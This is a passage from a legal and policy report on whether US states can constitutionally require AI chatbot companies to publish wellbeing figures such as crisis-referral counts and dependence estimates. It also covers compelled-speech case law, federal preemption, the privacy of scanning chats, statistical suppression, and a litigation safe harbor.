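- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial," which need only be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

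The last standard comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel, a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer's advertisement. The advertisement told clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but not that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. Judges still disagree about whether this lenient standard extends beyond misleading advertising.

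Courts also disagree about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because the notices concerned abortion. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld a notice about cell phone radiation. But courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about whether chatbots make people lonelier, so a company could cite these cases to challenge a law that treated the harm as settled.

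### Why California's reporting law failed

The leading case on compelled reports by technology companies concerns AB 587, a 2022 California law. It required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how their rules defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. California later added drug distribution to the list. For each category, companies also had to report how many posts they had flagged, how many they had acted on and how many times people had viewed those posts. Companies could be fined up to $15,000 per violation per day.

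X, formerly Twitter, sued. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they weren't advertisements and companies had no economic motive to write them. A company also had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State." Whether a post about election fraud is misinformation is a political question, and a company that answers it reveals a political opinion.

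California argued that the law was only a transparency measure. Smith answered that it matters what a law requires companies to disclose. If every fact that might interest customers counted as commercial speech, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations.

The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which California didn't try to satisfy. Smith thought less intrusive rules could still inform the public. For example, a rule could require companies to say whether they moderate a category of content without having to define it, or to publish a sample of the posts they removed. But he did not say those rules would be constitutional.

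The court blocked the counts as well as the definitions, because the counts used the same categories. So a wellbeing metric won't get lenient review just because it is a number. But Smith distinguished AB 587 from a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" on moderation but didn't mention controversial topics. He also left open whether California could make companies describe in general how they enforce their rules. A count of what a company does is therefore easier to defend if it doesn't use a contested label from the state.

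### Rulings and lawsuits since then

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act requires companies to disclose how they monitor the same five subjects that AB 587 originally listed. In August 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed X's challenge to the act, as Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters. Two months earlier, New York's highest court had similarly concluded that another state law, on "hateful conduct" online, was probably valid because companies don't have to adopt the state's definition of the term, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026). New York may therefore be able to require a report that California can't, unless a higher court settles the matter.

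On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled again on whether companies can be made to report figures, in a case about California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court declined to block a requirement that large companies report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. The first reports were due the next day, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But the court held that the First Amendment was probably violated by two other requirements, which would have made companies report indirect emissions from sources they don't own or control, such as suppliers, and publish reports on their climate-related financial risks.

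Stempel (2026) reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* that the US Chamber of Commerce and the other business groups that sued had won a partial victory. The result is encouraging for laws that require figures on a company's own conduct, but much less so for laws that require estimates about other people or written discussions of risk.

The first big test for AI companies concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to stop the law, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* standard, and warned that xAI might still win.

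In its brief *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A ruling that comparing AI models is a commercial purpose would considerably help a wellbeing mandate.

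Mandatory health warnings have had more trouble in court. A federal judge blocked Colorado's social media warnings for minors in November 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). Minnesota's attorney general agreed to delay enforcing the state's warning law so that the court could first consider a motion to dismiss the challenge (MPR News). NetChoice, the trade association behind these cases, has also challenged California's warnings (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). In November 2026 it sued New York over what Foster (*NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026) calls state-scripted messages.

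A law that dictated where a wellbeing figure appeared could turn the figure into a warning. For example, it could require a company to display "1.8 million people may be too attached to this product" on its login screen. Parents would be more likely to see that message than a table on the company's website, but a court would also be more likely to block it.

In its pending suit over Minnesota's requirement to publish usage statistics, NetChoice also argues that the law takes companies' trade secrets without compensation and demands data from far beyond Minnesota. The trade-secret objection has some force for product experiments, which could show competitors which designs work, but less for rounded percentiles of time spent that are published several months late. A state could answer the objection about out-of-state data by requiring data only on its own residents, though its figures would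 then depend on smaller samples.

Nobody appears to have sued yet over the duty to report crisis referrals in California, Oregon or Washington. FIRE, a free speech organization, has criticized California's SB 243 for targeting "rewarding" chat features without defining them, but not for requiring the referral count.

### Testing three possible duties

Requiring companies to publish a count of crisis referrals is the legally safest of three duties a state might consider. The company sent the referrals, so it would be reporting its own conduct, like a factory reporting its emissions. It wouldn't have to say whether anyone was harmed or whether suicide prevention works. It could still argue that the count isn't commercial speech because it isn't an advertisement, but it would struggle to identify any opinion the law forced it to express.

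Requiring an estimate of how many users are "emotionally dependent" under a state's definition is legally riskier. The People-First bill's definition, for example, would include people whom the chatbot may be helping. A company could argue that calling these users dependent endorses the state's opinion about which relationships are healthy. The state could reply that dependence on a product isn't a political issue like hate speech, and that customers would want to know about it. Either side might win, and the outcome could differ between New York and California.

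Lawmakers could make this duty legally safer by asking companies for observable facts, without requiring them to use a contested label such as "dependence". A company might report the share of users who wrote that they couldn't cope without the chatbot, or the answers to a standard questionnaire. The state could then describe those figures as signs of dependence in its own report, since it is free to express its own view. Sending the data to an official is not enough, because AB 587 required companies to send their reports to the attorney general and that requirement still failed in court.

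Requiring companies to explain in writing how their products harm users carries the most legal risk. Another California law required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement under strict scrutiny because it made companies "opine on" children's exposure to harmful content. The climate risk reports ran into similar legal problems. An American version of the EU's risk assessments would therefore be vulnerable, and so might the part of the People-First bill that makes companies publish information about their risk assessments.

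The reporting duty least likely to be struck down is also the least informative about how users are doing. A sensible law would put the referral count, hours of use and signs of dependence in separate sections, and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down another. When the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of AB 587, it had to send the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the rest could remain in force without them.

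### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law could still override a state mandate that satisfies the First Amendment. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It told the Commerce Department to look for, among other things, laws that might unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose information. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* notes that the order exempts child safety protections from its plan for overriding state laws. The order can't override state laws by itself, since only Congress or a federal court can do that.

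Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But the federal Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act could also displace state chatbot laws. In May 2026, 44 attorneys general opposed the bill because they believed it would broadly override state protections for minors, including protections that cover chatbots, according to *Attorney General Ellison and bipartisan coalition oppose KIDS Act* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

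The child safety exception in the executive order's plan could lead states to require figures only for minors. Such a law would be safer from the plan than one like Oregon's, which covers users of all ages. But it would leave out distressed adults, and companies often don't know which users are minors.

### The privacy cost

To estimate how many users are in distress, a company has to analyze some of their most private writing. The analysis may also create new information about them, such as a database label marking someone as probably depressed when they have never told anyone they are. If the company keeps that label, a hacker might steal it, or an employee might find a use for it in advertising.

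A ban on inferring people's vulnerabilities would prevent this, but it would also prevent measurement unless it made an exception for safety and compliance, as the People-First bill does. A law with such an exception should set a deadline for companies to delete the labels. A company could count its flagged users at the end of each quarter, keep the total and erase the list of names.

EU law is stricter because the General Data Protection Regulation bans processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The EU's highest court has held that sensitive facts a company can infer from other data may also be protected. A label such as "possible suicidal planning" is therefore very likely health data, while "talks to the chatbot every night" may not be. A mandate could make measurement easier to justify in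 Europe by supplying a legal basis and safeguards that a voluntary study would lack.

Companies already do much of this scanning. A chatbot can't refer a suicidal user to a helpline unless some program has detected the suicidal message, and OpenAI has already published estimates based on its users' conversations. For companies that already scan, counting the flagged messages adds little intrusion. But a mandate would introduce scanning at an app like Chub AI, which didn't look for self-harm. Looking for dependence also requires following a person over weeks, whereas a single message can be enough to trigger a crisis referral.

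A mandate could also disadvantage products that protect privacy well. A service that encrypts chats so that it can't read them couldn't run a classifier on its servers. Lawmakers could let it use voluntary surveys instead, since a rule that punished it for not reading its users' chats would be hard to defend.

#### What sampling and suppression can do

Large companies can scan a random sample of users instead of everyone. Suppose OpenAI randomly chose 1 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or one in 1,200. If 0.15% of users showed a certain sign, the sample would include about 1,500 of them, and chance would move that number by only about 5% either way. A companion app with 100,000 users would have only 150 such people, so it would need to check nearly everyone to get a usable figure.

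Publishing totals instead of individual records protects most people, but small totals can still expose someone. If a school's chatbot provider reported that one student in a class of 30 had written about suicide, classmates would soon try to guess who it was. Statistical agencies often deal with this through small-cell suppression, which means withholding any count below a minimum, such as 10.

Withholding one number isn't always enough to protect users' privacy. Suppose a company reports that 43 of its app's users in a state showed signs of suicidal planning, of whom 21 were aged 18 to 24 and 18 were older. It withholds the number of minors, but anyone can subtract 39 from 43 and get 4. The company would have to withhold a second age group as well, or combine four quarters and report about 16 minors for the year. The annual figure is safer, but it would delay evidence of a problem that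 began with last month's update.

With either technique, clinicians still have to read some conversations to check the classifier. Companies could ask users for permission and pay them, though people who agree may have less to hide. An auditor could also read the conversations on the company's own computers, with names removed and no copies taken away.

Companies already face lawsuits over who can read chats. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) counted 30 suits in 2025 that accused companies using chatbots of illegal wiretapping, up from two in 2021. A mandate should therefore state what auditors may see. Otherwise, a company might be unable to comply with it without breaking wiretapping law.

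### Figures as evidence in court

People who sue a company for negligence usually have to show that it knew, or should have known, that its product was dangerous, and the company's own measurements are good evidence of what it knew. At the trial that led to the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube, the plaintiff's lawyers used Meta research that found parental supervision did little to curb teenagers' compulsive use. School districts suing Meta have similarly used its halted Mercury study.

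What a company knew about harm also matters in lawsuits that states bring. A judge let Minnesota's suit against TikTok go ahead because it concerned how the app's features "are designed to facilitate known harm," according to *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). States can also use evidence of what companies knew to defend their laws. *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) compares social media companies to tobacco companies that promised their products were safe despite knowing better, and cites the platforms' internal studies.

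Chatbot companies can expect the same treatment. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman to give other plaintiffs a model to follow. Private lawsuits may increase too, because the right of individuals to sue is one of the main trends in this year's chatbot laws (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

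A published figure wouldn't be enough to win a case against the company, because it can't prove that the chatbot contributed to any one person's death. It could even help the company against a charge of deception, because the company could say it had disclosed the risk. The figure would most damage the company's defense if it rose for several quarters and the company did nothing.

The threat of lawsuits can encourage companies to fix their chatbots. A company that reports a bad number knows that the next injured user's lawyer will ask what it did in response. It also has less reason to fear that a fix will be used against it, because US federal courts generally don't allow a later repair as proof that the company was at fault.

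The threat of lawsuits can also discourage measurement. Suppose a company is considering a voluntary study of dependence that would cost $500,000, and a bad result would raise its chance of losing a $200 million case by five percentage points. That adds $10 million to its expected damages, 20 times the cost of the study. The study might prevent injuries that would have cost even more, but the company would have to weigh those uncertain savings against a definite warning from its lawyers. A mandate would require companies to measure what it covers, but they would still be tempted to skip other studies or choose a classifier cutoff that identifies fewer people.

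### A limited safe harbor

Lawmakers could reduce this temptation with a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from some of the legal consequences of honest reporting. American road safety law provides a precedent. Congress paid states to find and fix dangerous stretches of road, but states feared that crash victims would use the resulting surveys against them in lawsuits. In 1987 Congress barred the surveys as evidence in those lawsuits. The Supreme Court upheld the protection in 2003 but read it narrowly, so victims could still obtain records that police had collected for their own purposes.

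A similar rule for chatbots could stop plaintiffs from using a required prevalence estimate to prove negligence. Companies would then have less reason to choose definitions that make the estimate small. Injured users would lose some evidence, but a prevalence estimate is weak evidence of what happened to any one person. They would still need the conversations, the company's emails and its product experiments, so the rule shouldn't keep any of those out of court. If it did, a company could shield a damaging experiment by including it in a quarterly report.

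The protection should also be temporary and depend on honest reporting. A company might get 12 months to reduce a problem after first reporting it. After that, a court could consider the figure and the company's failure to act. A company that altered its data or missed a deadline would lose the protection immediately. Regulators should be able to use the figures from the start, because the threat of official action is one of the main reasons to expect a mandate to work.

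A state could only partly protect companies from having their reported metrics used as evidence against them. Its rule on evidence wouldn't bind courts in other states, and federal courts mostly follow their own rules. Figures that a company reported honestly under California law could still be used against it at a trial in Texas. Congress could solve this with a national safe harbor, but companies would probably also ask it to override the state laws that require them to report.
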